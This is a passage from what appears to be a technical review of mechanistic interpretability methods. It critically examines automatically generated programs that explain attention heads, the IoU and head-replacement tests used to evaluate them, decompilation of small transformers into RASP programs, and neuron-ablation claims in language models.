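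This unification loses some detail. Any neuron that follows a cosine is positive on one continuous stretch of its circle, so activity on approximate cosets rules out little. McCracken and colleagues treat clocks and pizzas as different ways to carry out the same abstract algorithm. Under Méloux and colleagues' definition, a coarse account and a detailed one can both be right, but the coarse one does not determine which detailed account is true. The matrix account also remains in use. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026), a workshop paper, extends it to multiplication modulo certain numbers, which does not form a group.

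Even where researchers agree on the algorithm, its implementation can vary. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 with different learning rules. A standard rule concentrated the calculation in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer. A rule that gave every neuron an equally strong learning signal spread the calculation over the equivalent of about 254. Both networks used the same algorithm, but the second tolerated the loss of neurons better. The damage from an ablation therefore depends partly on how widely a network distributes its calculation.

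Sager and colleagues also report that their networks did not use the pizza algorithm that Zhong and colleagues had described. This seems to contradict the finding that pizzas are the norm, but the networks' inputs may explain the difference. Sager and colleagues supplied the two numbers side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks with a similar design keep the two circles separate in the first layer instead of adding them, so that layer forms neither a clock nor a pizza.

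## Python programs written to explain attention heads

Researchers could check their explanations of the group-multiplication networks on every possible input, but this is impossible for a language model, which accepts an unlimited variety of texts and may have hundreds of attention heads. Hayes and colleagues therefore automated both writing and checking the explanations. They had one language model write a Python function for each of the 1,664 heads in four other models, then ran those four with some of the functions replacing the heads' own attention. Many functions passed this test, but many heads can also be removed with little effect, so a successful replacement doesn't by itself show that the function describes what the head does.

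### Logical formulas for neurons

In the earlier *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for logical formulas, rather than code, that describe when a neuron in an image classifier is active. One example is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The formulas used AND, OR and NOT to combine concepts from a library of 1,105 labelled ones. The search extended each of the ten best formulas with one more concept, then kept the ten best results.

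Each formula's score was its intersection over union (IoU), the number of places where the neuron is active and the formula is true, divided by the number where either is the case. For one neuron, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula covering several kinds of sports field, but not football fields, reached 0.17. The average across the layer rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, so even the longer formulas matched the neurons poorly.

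*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) improves the search so that it provably finds a formula with the highest IoU, but other formulas could still have the same score.

IoU can rule out overly broad explanations that some simpler scores accept. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) considers a neuron that is active only for dogs and cats. Recall, the share of the neuron's active inputs that an explanation covers, is perfect for both "pet" and "animal". IoU is perfect only for "pet", because "animal" also covers inputs that leave the neuron inactive. But only a perfect IoU rules out an overly broad explanation, and perfect scores are rare in practice.

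### From recorded attention to a program

For each token, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can attend to. It then uses these weights to average those tokens' value vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from the tokens. An output matrix converts this average into the head's contribution to the network. The weights for a text form a square table with one row per token, and each program predicts this table.

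Hayes and colleagues' pipeline has five steps:

1. Run the target model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and record each head's attention tables.
2. Keep the largest 2.5% of the weights and list the token pairs they connect in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens.
3. Ask a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, for a Python function that takes the text and returns an attention table. The function can use software libraries for arithmetic and grammar.
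4. Compare its tables with the real ones, show the language model the best and worst matches, and ask for one revision.
5. Keep whichever version fits better on stories withheld from the first four steps.

The whole library cost about $150 and came from fewer than 4,000 candidates, or between two and three per head.

An earlier project page by Hayes, Andreas and Li, *Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*, gives three short example programs. One puts all of nearly every token's attention on the next token. Another divides each token's attention evenly among all later punctuation marks, or puts it on the token itself if there are none. The third runs a grammar parser and connects each word to the words that depend on it. The parser is separate software, so a head that matches this program can't be literally following its steps, and the program at most describes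 a regularity in where the head attends.

### What an IoU score leaves open

For attention weights, IoU is the sum of the smaller value in each position divided by the sum of the larger one. Let a be one row of true weights and b the program's prediction for that row. Both add up to 1, so

$$\sum_i \min(a_i,b_i) + \sum_i \max(a_i,b_i) = 2$$

The difference between the two sums is the total of the absolute differences |aᵢ − bᵢ|. Half of that total is called the total variation distance, d, so

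$$\sum_i \max(a_i,b_i) - \sum_i \min(a_i,b_i) = 2d$$

Solving the two equations gives 1 − d for the sum of the smaller values and 1 + d for the sum of the larger ones. *Guaranteed Deterministic Bounds on the Total Variation Distance between Univariate Mixtures* (2018) gives the same identities for continuous distributions. Therefore

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{1-d}{1+d}$$

The distance d is the share of attention that the program puts on the wrong tokens. An IoU of 0.69 corresponds to a d of about 18%. The same relation holds for a whole table if d is averaged over its rows. IoU therefore measures how much attention a program misplaces, but not which tokens gain or lose it.

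Suppose a token gives 0.9 of its weight to the first token in the text and 0.1 to another. Two different predictions then have the same IoU:

| Prediction | Sum of smaller values | Sum of larger values | IoU | Jensen–Shannon score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.036 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.010 |

The last column uses the measure Hayes and colleagues used to compare candidates while the programs were still being written. It compares each row with the midpoint between the two, and the second prediction scores clearly better. They used IoU for the final evaluation, so two programs that tied on IoU might not have tied during the search.

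The two predictions can also change the head's output in opposite directions. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) reports that when a head attends mostly to the first token, that token's value vector is usually much smaller than the others. If that vector is zero and the other token's value vector is v, the head's true output is 0.1v. The prediction (1, 0) changes the output to zero, and (0.8, 0.2) doubles it to 0.2v.

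Step 2 of the pipeline makes this problem worse. It keeps only the largest weights, so it is likely to leave the 0.1 weight out of the prompt, even though that weight produces the head's entire output.

A program can also misplace a lot of attention without changing the output. Suppose three tokens have values 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 1, although the IoU between them is only 0.43. In *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved that infinitely many sets of weights generally give the same output when a text has more tokens than the head has dimensions (64 in BERT, an early language model). *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) calls this a real problem for relatively long inputs.

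Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the attention that has no effect on the output. When they did this in BERT, a peak of attention to separator tokens in the middle layers disappeared. A program that reproduced this peak would have had a higher IoU, even though the peak had no effect on the output.

### How well the programs fit

Hayes and colleagues compared the programs with three baselines. One gives each token's full weight to a random token, another sends every token's weight to the same random token, and the third spreads it evenly. In all four models, the best program for each head did much better than these on average. In three of the models, the average rose with the model's size:

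| Model | Heads | Mean best IoU | Attention on the wrong tokens at that IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.69 | 18% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 0.74 | 15% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 0.79 | 12% |

The fourth model, BERT-base, had the worst fit. Its heads can attend to tokens on both sides, whereas heads in the other three can attend only to the current token and earlier ones. This restriction makes their attention easier to predict. For example, the first token can attend only to itself, so any valid program gets the first row of the attention matrix right.

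Hayes and colleagues suggest that scores rise with model size because larger models have more heads, each with a narrower role. Scores could also rise because larger models have more heads that simply attend to the first token. The appendix reports that a small set of recurring programs accounts for nearly all of Llama-3B's heads. It also describes Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate compared with GPT-2's high-confidence matches, which is hard to reconcile with Llama-3B's average of 0.79. The trend is uncertain because it is based on only three backward-looking models.

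### Many heads fit another head's program better

Hayes and colleagues scored each head against every program written for the same model. For many heads, the best-scoring program was written for a different head. This is unsurprising, since few candidates were written for each head and a head's own program had to beat 143 others in GPT-2 and 703 in TinyLlama.

Hayes and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. That is plausible, but a program that fits many heads can't explain how they differ. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports removing heads that gave similarly high attention to "sink" tokens, such as the first token, which attract attention despite carrying little meaning. Removing some of these heads improved performance, while removing others reduced it.

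Hayes and colleagues also acknowledge large differences among heads with similar programs. Many of these heads attend mainly to the first token but occasionally do something else. Missing these exceptions barely lowers a program's IoU. If a head attends only to the first token in 95% of rows and only to other tokens in the remaining 5%, a program that always chooses the first token has an IoU of 0.95/1.05, or about 0.90. Yet the 5% might be the only rows where the head affects the model's output.

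### Replacing attention with a program's output

Hayes and colleagues also tested the programs by replacing a head's attention table with a program's prediction while the model was running. They left the value vectors and output matrix unchanged, so the program set where the head attended, but the model's own weights still determined what information it passed on.

They replaced the heads with the highest IoU first and measured perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Replacing up to 25% of heads raised perplexity by 16%, which would take it from 10 to 11.6. When they used a simple positional pattern instead of the programs, replacing only 5% of TinyLlama's heads raised its perplexity by more than 1,000%.

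The perplexity test used the same collection of stories that was used to write the programs, so Hayes and colleagues also tested the models on six multiple-choice benchmarks covering science, everyday physics, common sense, and cause and effect. They could replace 30–40% of heads without a significant loss of accuracy. They conclude that their method can "almost completely capture the functional role" of those heads.

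This conclusion assumes that the model's performance depends on those heads, which a comparison with a positional pattern can't establish. If a model performs just as well without a head, its performance with a program in that head's place is not evidence that the program is right.

Other researchers have found many such heads. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) deleted heads one at a time from three models and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Deleting heads that attended mostly to the first token barely changed accuracy. When they pruned such heads from Gemma-3-4B at a ratio of 12.5%, its average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell only from 0.648 to 0.641. Hayes and colleagues used three of the same benchmarks, but on different models.

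In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 14 models, including Llama-3.2-3B. By choosing heads separately for each input, they could zero out more than 12% of them on average while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. The size of a head's output was a better indicator of inactivity than its attention weights, because a head can spread its attention over several tokens and still have an output close to zero.

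For some heads, replacing the attention pattern with a program's output is nearly the same as deleting the head. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, a program that sends all attention to that token makes the head's output close to zero too. A positional pattern that sends attention elsewhere makes the head pass on information it would normally leave out. This may explain why the positional baseline did so much damage, and it makes that baseline easy to beat.

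Comparing replacement with deletion gives four possible results:

| Deleting the head | Inserting the program | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| harmless | harmless | the model does not need the head on these inputs, so the test says little about the program |
| harmful | harmless | the program's attention pattern is good enough on these inputs |
| harmful | harmful | the program misses something the model needs |
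| harmless | harmful | the program makes the head pass on misleading information |

Only the second result is good causal evidence for a program, but an overall figure such as "25% of heads replaced" combines both results.

Across pairs of heads and programs, higher program IoU scores went with a smaller rise in perplexity, with a rank correlation stronger than 0.9 in every model. This could be because accurate programs preserve what heads do, or because first-token heads are both easy to describe and easy to remove. Comparing several programs for the same head would distinguish these explanations, because the head's importance would stay fixed.

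The benchmarks are also a lenient test. When Sok and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B at a ratio of 25%, its perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55, but its average accuracy fell only from 0.673 to 0.631. A model can therefore become much worse at predicting text while losing little accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

Hayes and colleagues justify explaining heads that a model doesn't need by citing earlier evidence that such heads can contain learned features that help predict how a model will generalize. This is a good reason to describe the heads' attention patterns, but replacing these heads tests a description very little, so the evidence for it has to come from how well it fits those patterns.

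A stricter comparison would replace each head's attention with its own average over many texts. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) did this for BERT and two related model families in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*. Performance fell by only 8% on average when they replaced every head's attention. RoBERTa-base scored 0.92 at finding names in text with its normal attention, 0.89 with constant averages and 0.57 with attention set to zero.

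A program could therefore do much better than deletion without correctly describing how attention changes from one text to another. To support that part of the explanation, the program would also have to do better than the constant average. It is unclear how much better it would have to do in newer models. Hassid and colleagues found that better models lost more performance when attention was held constant. They also trained a new classifier on top of each altered model, which may have compensated for some of the damage.

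### Sufficient on these texts, but not necessarily the mechanism

If deleting a head harms the model's performance but replacing the head's attention pattern with a program's does not, the program's pattern is sufficient on the texts tested, given the rest of the network. This doesn't show that the head computes its pattern the way the program does.

Suppose a head attends from each verb to its subject. One program could find the subject with a grammar parser, while another picks the first noun in the sentence. In "The dog chased the ball", both choose "dog". In "At the park, the dog chased the ball", the parser-based program still chooses "dog", but the other chooses "park". A collection of simple stories might contain too few sentences like the second example to separate the programs by score. Even if it contained enough, the head might use neither method, because earlier layers may already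 have identified the subject.

Guo and colleagues found that one head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B is dormant on Wikipedia articles, where it attends mostly to the first token and contributes little, but becomes active on computer code from GitHub. A program based only on the articles could describe it as a first-token head and pass both the IoU and replacement tests there, but would fail on code. Hayes and colleagues' project page lists whether heads keep the same function across all types of sentences as a question for future work. Their six benchmarks go beyond simple stories, but all consist of questions in ordinary language.

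Other simplified replacements have failed in a similar way. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes replacing parts of a model with simpler versions, for example by compressing the numbers from which it computes attention. The simplified models matched the originals closely on familiar kinds of data but less closely on new kinds, including unfamiliar programming languages. They often generalized worse, so someone who relied on them would have underestimated what the originals could do. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of such proxies among the open problems in interpretability.

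Evidence about the steps a head carries out has to come from the numbers it uses to compute attention. Researchers could alter the information a program depends on, such as a word's grammatical role, and check whether the head's attention changes as predicted. They could also derive a program from the model's weights instead of its recorded attention.

### Why write code instead of sentences

Hayes and colleagues argue that descriptions in ordinary language can be ambiguous and hard to formalize. "Attends to punctuation" could mean the next punctuation mark, the previous one or all of them, and it leaves open what happens when there are none. The punctuation program specifies all of this. Researchers can run it on new text, measure its errors and insert its output into the model. Hayes and colleagues also hope that programs will eventually let people edit models by changing code.

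Precision is useful, but it doesn't make a program the only one that fits the recorded texts. A Python program must have a rule for every case, including cases that never occurred in those texts. The rule for a text with no later punctuation, for example, is as definite as the rest of the code, even if nobody has checked it against the head.

Hayes and colleagues report several other limitations. For a substantial fraction of heads, even the best program had an IoU below 0.4, which means it put more than 43% of the attention on the wrong tokens. Many of the high-scoring programs were simple. Some models improved slightly when a few heads were replaced, which the researchers suggest may be similar to the effect of pruning. They recommend more rounds of revision with better feedback.

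Researchers could improve the feedback by including sentences for which candidate programs predict different attention patterns. Because the programs run automatically, researchers can take several with similar scores, search a large collection for such sentences, and record the real head's attention on them. In the verb-and-subject example, a few sentences that begin with "At the park" would be more informative than thousands more like "The dog chased the ball".

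## Programs extracted from a transformer's weights

Hayes and colleagues fitted their Python programs to recorded attention, so a program's steps did not have to match those of the head. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) instead derives programs from the weights of small transformers, each trained on a single task such as sorting a list. The method starts with a program that reproduces the network exactly, then simplifies it until a person can read it. Because the exact program follows mechanically from the weights, rival explanations can arise only during the simplification.

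### A language that mirrors the transformer

RASP, short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing, is a small programming language that Weiss and colleagues proposed in 2021 for reasoning about transformers. A RASP program starts with two sequences, which *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) describes as the user's tokens and their positions. It has three main operations, each modelled on part of a transformer:

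- **Select** decides how strongly each position attends to the others, like the scores in an attention head.
- **Aggregate** uses a selection to average information from several positions, like a head's output.
- **Element-wise operations** apply the same function separately at every position, like an MLP block.

*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) recounts that Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Friedman and colleagues worked in the other direction, training a restricted kind of transformer that converts directly into a program. Huang and colleagues work on transformers with the ordinary GPT-2 design and ordinary training.

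### From 16 million lines to three

Let tᵢ be a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks which token is at position i, and let pᵢ mark the position in the same way. The network's input at position i is Etᵢ + Ppᵢ, where E and P are learned tables of token and position vectors. An attention head scores an earlier position j by combining the two inputs through its matrices Q and K. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

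$$\begin{aligned}(Et_i + Pp_i)^\top Q^\top K\,(Et_j + Pp_j) ={}& t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K E)\,t_j + t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K P)\,p_j \\ &+ p_i^\top (P^\top Q^\top K E)\,t_j + p_i^\top (P^\top Q^\top K P)\,p_j\end{aligned}$$

Each term becomes one select line in the program. The matrix in the first term has a row and a column for every token, so a reader can look up how strongly "a" attends to "b". The network's internal numbers, which have no such meaning, no longer appear.

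Layer normalization complicates this expansion because it rescales the numbers at each position by their spread, which varies with the input. Huang and colleagues replace the spread with a constant, which they train to keep the network's output as close as possible to the original. They prove that if the replacement doesn't change the output, the resulting program computes exactly what the network does.

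The exact program is too long to read because it has a separate variable for every path that information can take. In a network with four heads per layer, each variable can pass through one of the heads or none, and then through the MLP block or around it, so the number of variables grows tenfold per layer. Each head also needs a line for every pair of variables.

| Layer | Variables before the layer | Attention lines in the layer | Variables after the layer |
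|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,680 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,800 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,008,000 | 20,000 |

With the MLP and output lines, the program has 56 lines for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 for a four-layer one.

Pruning removes most of these lines. The method gives each connection a trainable gate, and training balances closing as many gates as possible against keeping the output close to the original. A closed gate replaces the information on its connection with a learned constant. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the method first prunes whole connections between components, then separates the remaining paths.

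Huang and colleagues trained networks of both sizes to find the most frequent character in a string, and both programs shrank to the same three lines:

1. Average the token markers over all positions so far.
2. Use each token's average as its score.
3. Turn the scores into a prediction.

For the string "b a b c b", with a marker at each end, the averages are 3/7 for "b" and 1/7 for each other symbol, so the program predicts "b".

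Finally, the method tries to replace each remaining matrix and MLP with an operation from a library, such as "attend to the same token" or "attend to the previous position". For copying a string without repeated tokens, the resulting program consisted entirely of library operations. This program is the induction-head circuit described earlier, which the method found automatically.

### Which networks yielded programs

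Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program made the same prediction as the network at every scored position. They trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they looked for the settings that did best on long inputs. The formal languages in the table are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as having an even number of a's.

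| | Generalized to long inputs | Program extracted | Did not generalize | Program extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The method succeeded on eight algorithmic tasks: finding the most frequent character, finding the majority bit, finding three interleaved majority bits, sorting, counting, and three kinds of copying. It failed on addition, on copying strings with many repeats, and on parity (whether a string has an even number of 1s).

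This pattern fits a conjecture that transformers generalize to longer inputs when a short RASP program solves the task. Huang and colleagues call their results the most direct evidence so far that transformers implement such programs internally. They also consider the failures informative, because a network that relies on rough shortcuts may contain no short program.

Extraction can also fail for other reasons. The method extracted programs for nested brackets with maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12, but not 3, although the depth-3 network was 100% accurate at every length. Replacing layer normalization with the constant had failed in that network, as it had for the other four languages on which networks generalized without yielding a program. Theory predicts that one of those four has no program in a closely related programming language, but a short program almost certainly exists for depth 3.

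Program extraction was also less closely linked to generalization when Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. At least three of the 80 networks yielded a program but did not generalize, and at least three others generalized but did not yield a program.

### Where rival programs can enter

Two programs that each meet the 90% threshold for matching the network can differ from each other on up to 20% of inputs. The threshold is strict for long outputs, since matching all 100 tokens of an output 90% of the time would take about 99.9% accuracy per token if errors were independent. But errors may be concentrated in one kind of input that the program consistently gets wrong. Some of the published programs fall below the threshold. After the library step, the match fell from 92% to 80% for one interleaved-majorities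 program and from 94% to 86% for one of the counting programs.

The penalty for keeping connections also affects the program. Huang and colleagues pruned each of 21 networks many times with different penalties and compared all the results that scored above 90%. For ten networks, every run gave the published program. For 17, including those ten, each run's circuit contained the published circuit or was contained in it, so the runs differed mainly in detail. For the other four, at least one run kept a circuit that neither contained the published one nor was contained in it, so these networks are the most likely to have truly competing programs. This stability is encouraging, but it is partly a result of the method, because later pruning stages continued from selected earlier runs instead of starting over.

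Pruning also searches only for a sufficient program. If two heads do the same job, pruning can remove either one, as in the earlier example where node A and node B each sufficed. A three-line program for a network with 16 heads therefore does not show that the other 15 did nothing.

For attention and output matrices, the method tries the library's operations in a fixed order and accepts the first whose match to the network is close enough to the pruned program's, so the order decides which operation is chosen when several qualify. In the published programs, it replaced only 34% of select operations, 30% of output operations and 19% of MLP operations. It trains the remaining matrices further to make them sparse and close to whole numbers. This training uses the task loss, which rewards correct answers rather than agreement with the network, although the method stops if the match falls too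 far. People then interpret these matrices from heatmaps.

Different random seeds produce different networks, so comparing their programs shows how far a finding carries over from one network to another, not whether a single network has rival explanations. On the most-frequent-character task, ten networks had seven different pruned circuits but only one program, so the same algorithm ran in different places. For copying a string backwards, nine extractions gave four programs, and even in networks with identical circuits the corresponding matrices had an average correlation of only 0.67.

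### Two programs for one task

Huang and colleagues report two programs for copying strings in which tokens may repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens do not. In the string 3 5 3 7, a network that has just copied a 3 must also use the token before it to determine whether 5 or 7 comes next. One program combines each token with the two before it, assigns every possible triple its own category, and looks for a triple that overlaps with the current one. The other program makes two simpler comparisons, one for each token of the pair, and adds the scores, so that the position where both match scores highest.

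The simpler program comes from the network's weights at training step 3,300, and the one with triples comes from its weights at the end of training, so both can be correct. Huang and colleagues conclude that the mechanism kept changing after performance had levelled off.

The match scores alone could not have shown this. The simpler program copies 99% of strings correctly, and the final network copies at least 99.7% correctly in every range of lengths. Their outputs must therefore agree on roughly 98% of strings or more. The program extracted from the final network matches it on only 91%. Judged by its output, the program from the earlier weights is the better explanation of the later ones. (The published figures do not always obey this arithmetic. The program for copying strings without repeats has a score of 100% on the task but a match of only 94% with a network that is over 99% accurate,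 so one of these numbers may be a misprint.)

The same holds for any network that is nearly always right, since every correct program for the task will match it. Evidence that the final network uses triples therefore has to come from its weights. At step 3,300, the method could split the MLP into separate functions of single inputs without losing the match, but in the final network it could not. This suggests that the final MLP combines several tokens, though it does not prove that the MLP uses one category per triple.

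### Longer inputs as a test of the program

Agreement on inputs longer than any in the network's training data is a weaker test of an extracted program if the method used such inputs to choose the program. Huang and colleagues pruned on inputs of up to 150 tokens, so agreement on these longer inputs shows a fit to them rather than a successful prediction of the network's output.

Extracting a program on short inputs and then testing it on long ones would show whether it predicts the network's behavior. Huang and colleagues did something close to this with six networks that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens but failed on longer inputs. Extraction restricted to short inputs produced programs for three of the six. All three would have counted as successes if judged only on short inputs, but none explained the failure on longer inputs, where layer normalization began to matter and the programs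 no longer matched the network.

A network's mistakes are more useful than its right answers for telling rival programs apart, because all correct programs give the same right answers. The program for brackets nested to depth 2 counts opening and closing brackets with unequal weights. It works perfectly up to 150 tokens, but Huang and colleagues note that the unequal weights may cause errors on much longer strings. Researchers could use the program to calculate where those errors should begin. If a network that accepts longer inputs then failed at that point, the failure would be hard to explain with a rival program that weights the brackets equally.

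### An architecture built for formula search

Researchers can also design the network so that its parts are easy to translate. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Discrete Transformer, which keeps its intermediate results as separate named numbers instead of mixing them in one vector. Each attention head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP reads two numbers and outputs one. During training, a temperature setting gradually forces the network to make definite choices about which numbers to read.

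The limit of two inputs makes symbolic regression practical, because PySR only has to find a formula in two variables, a far smaller search than one over a whole layer. The method checks whether each attention head attends at a fixed distance or picks the largest or smallest recent value. It then substitutes the pieces into one another, working back from the output.

For example, one network had to say whether the current bit x and the previous bit p differ. Two of its heads fetched p, and PySR described one MLP as

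$$v = 3.57\,(p - 0.41)(x - 0.41) - 0.61$$

The output was −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.10p₁ + 0.07p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the two copies of p. Apart from rounding, this multiplies out to x + p − 2xp, the algebraic form of exclusive or.

The final formula still doesn't show how the heads divide the work, because any two weights on the copies of p that add up to 0.17 would give the same output. The MLP's formula is also uncertain for inputs outside the data, because x and p are always 0 or 1 and PySR was fitted to only four distinct input pairs. A formula of the form a + bx + cp + dxp can fit any four output values on those pairs exactly. On these inputs, x + p − 2xp also equals (x − p)² and |x − p|. Feeding the MLP fractions would show which formula it follows, but the network never receives fractions on this task.

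Zhang and colleagues compared their results with those of MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), which Michaud and colleagues introduced in 2024 for recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a hidden state, a list of numbers, from each step to the next. According to Zhang and colleagues, MIPS approximates the hidden states by whole numbers and then searches for formulas relating them. The choice of whole numbers is partly arbitrary. For example, with each input x, a running total h becomes h + x, while a state g that stores twice the total becomes g + 2x. Halving g at the end gives the same output. As with the messages between particles, a reader needs both the update rule and the output rule to know what the network computes.

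| | MIPS | Discrete Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-number tasks with perfect accuracy | 21 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Tasks with continuous quantities | not applicable | 5, all with small errors |

The Discrete Transformer's worst result was 2% accuracy on a task about motion in a magnetic field. The comparison leaves out MIPS tasks whose rules PySR's operations could not express, such as recognizing palindromes.

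Changing the architecture changed the program. To find the larger of two numbers, the network normally used an MLP. When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, it learned an attention head that picks the larger value directly. On a task about a spring, the usual rule was

$$y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$$

When they hid the last two outputs from the network, it found

$$y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$$

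Substituting the first rule for yₜ₋₁ gives the second rule. Zhang and colleagues present the designer's control over the program as an advantage for anyone looking for a particular form of algorithm. It also means the program reflects the designer's restrictions as well as the task, so it is weak evidence about how an ordinary transformer would do the same job.

### Networks with a planted program

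With Tracr, researchers know which program produced the weights, so they can test recovery against ground truth. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes benchmarks built from known circuits as the clearest established source of ground truth for locating circuits.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled each one into transformer weights with Tracr. They then trained another transformer to write the program from the weights. On 1,000 new programs, its output was functionally equivalent to the original in 73% of cases and identical to it in 26%, so in about 47% of cases it wrote a different program that behaved correctly.

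Many of these differences may be harmless. In one example, the planted program and the answer differed only in that one took the absolute value of a number and the other replaced negative values with zero. The number was a count, so it was never negative and both steps left it unchanged. In a sample of 10,000 random programs, about 60% gave the same outputs on 1,000 test inputs as at least one other program in the data set, although only about 5% were exact duplicates. Thurnherr and Riesen add that two programs might even compile to the same weights. In that case, no method could identify from the network which one the researchers had planted.

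Interventions can reveal more than outputs do, at least when researchers know what to look for. In *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, Lžičař (2026) used Tracr to compile two RASP programs that both check whether the previous token is "a" and the current token is "b". The programs agreed at all 98 positions in the 30 possible binary strings of up to four tokens. Tracr stores each intermediate result along known directions in the network's activations. Lžičař tested whether changing the strength of a pair of directions could account for the effect of removing the correct pair.

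At the intermediate steps, the correct directions predicted the effect almost perfectly, while pairs from other steps had relative errors of at least 0.67. The best of 500 random pairs came closer, with errors between 0.009 and 0.058. At the final output, every random pair did as well as the correct one. The test also failed to distinguish the correct directions in three of the four intermediate tasks when Lžičař let the two directions mix freely, just as flexible transformations weakened the evidence in causal abstraction. Because the compiler's own directions defined the effect to be explained, the experiment shows that interventions can confirm a known mechanism but does not show that they can discover an unknown one.

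Compiled networks are also an easy case. Thurnherr and Riesen note that compiled weights are mostly zeros with a clear structure, whereas trained weights are dense and disorderly. High recovery rates on compiled networks would not guarantee similar rates on trained ones, and even for compiled networks the exact program was often not recovered.

### What restriction settles and what it costs

The best argument for restricting the language to RASP is that its operations correspond to the transformer's own. Shrinking the candidate library left the colour neuron with only one explanation, but nothing about the neuron justified that library. In Huang and colleagues' programs, however, a select line comes from a particular head's matrices. This correspondence rules out explanations that a general Python program allows, such as a head that runs a grammar parser. The choice among several short programs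 still depends on the pruning, the library and the inputs.

Restricting the architecture can remove the gap between program and network altogether. In the Transformer Programs of Friedman and colleagues, a trained network makes only discrete choices, which researchers translate directly into Python, so there is little doubt that the code describes the network. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) shows how useful this is. One program, which reports how often each value appears in a list, passed every sampled test but answered six when given seven copies of the number 4. Reading the code revealed that the program counted to seven correctly but couldn't output seven, because seven was never the answer in a training example and so was missing from the list of possible answers.

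A second network with the same design failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs, too few for a random test to find reliably. The researchers then added training examples with larger counts and trained five new networks, which answered every input correctly. Testing every input in a limited set establishes what a program does on that set, which testing only a sample cannot do.

This approach can reduce accuracy. Partway through training on addition, one network gave completely correct answers 90.5% of the time while its choices were still soft mixtures, but the program extracted at that point was correct only 14.2% of the time. On ranking values by frequency, the best standard program predicted 82.9% of individual tokens correctly but only 16.5% of whole answers. Even exact code can be hard to understand. Lee and colleagues traced individual ranking errors to particular counts and weights,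 but did not recover the full ranking algorithm.

Restrictions also limit which tasks a network can learn. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, MLPs with two inputs failed to compute the parity of the last three bits, but MLPs with three inputs succeeded. Allowing four inputs made the formulas for other tasks less accurate. Zhang and colleagues add that tasks combining information from many positions may need more layers as the input grows.

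The method of Huang and colleagues doesn't need the special architecture, but so far it has worked only on networks with at most four layers, each trained on one artificial task. They doubt that a simple RASP program could describe a whole language model, which learns grammar, facts and much else from varied text. But they think a language model might still contain short programs for particular jobs, since researchers have found induction heads in real models. To extract one, they would first have to separate the part of the model that does the job from the rest.

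## Neuron groups in pretrained language models

Researchers often remove a group of neurons from a language model and, if the model's answer changes, argue that the group does a certain job. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern language models have one main job and that researchers can therefore study them directly.

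*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes one of Goodfire's demonstrations. Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. When 18 neurons are removed, it answers "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" is 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91.

The random control shows that these 18 neurons matter more than most, but not whether the model needs all 18 or whether a different group would have the same effect. Yavuz asked these questions about groups of 12 neurons in smaller models, not about Goodfire's group. Twelve neurons have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one.

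### Twelve neurons with nearly constant values

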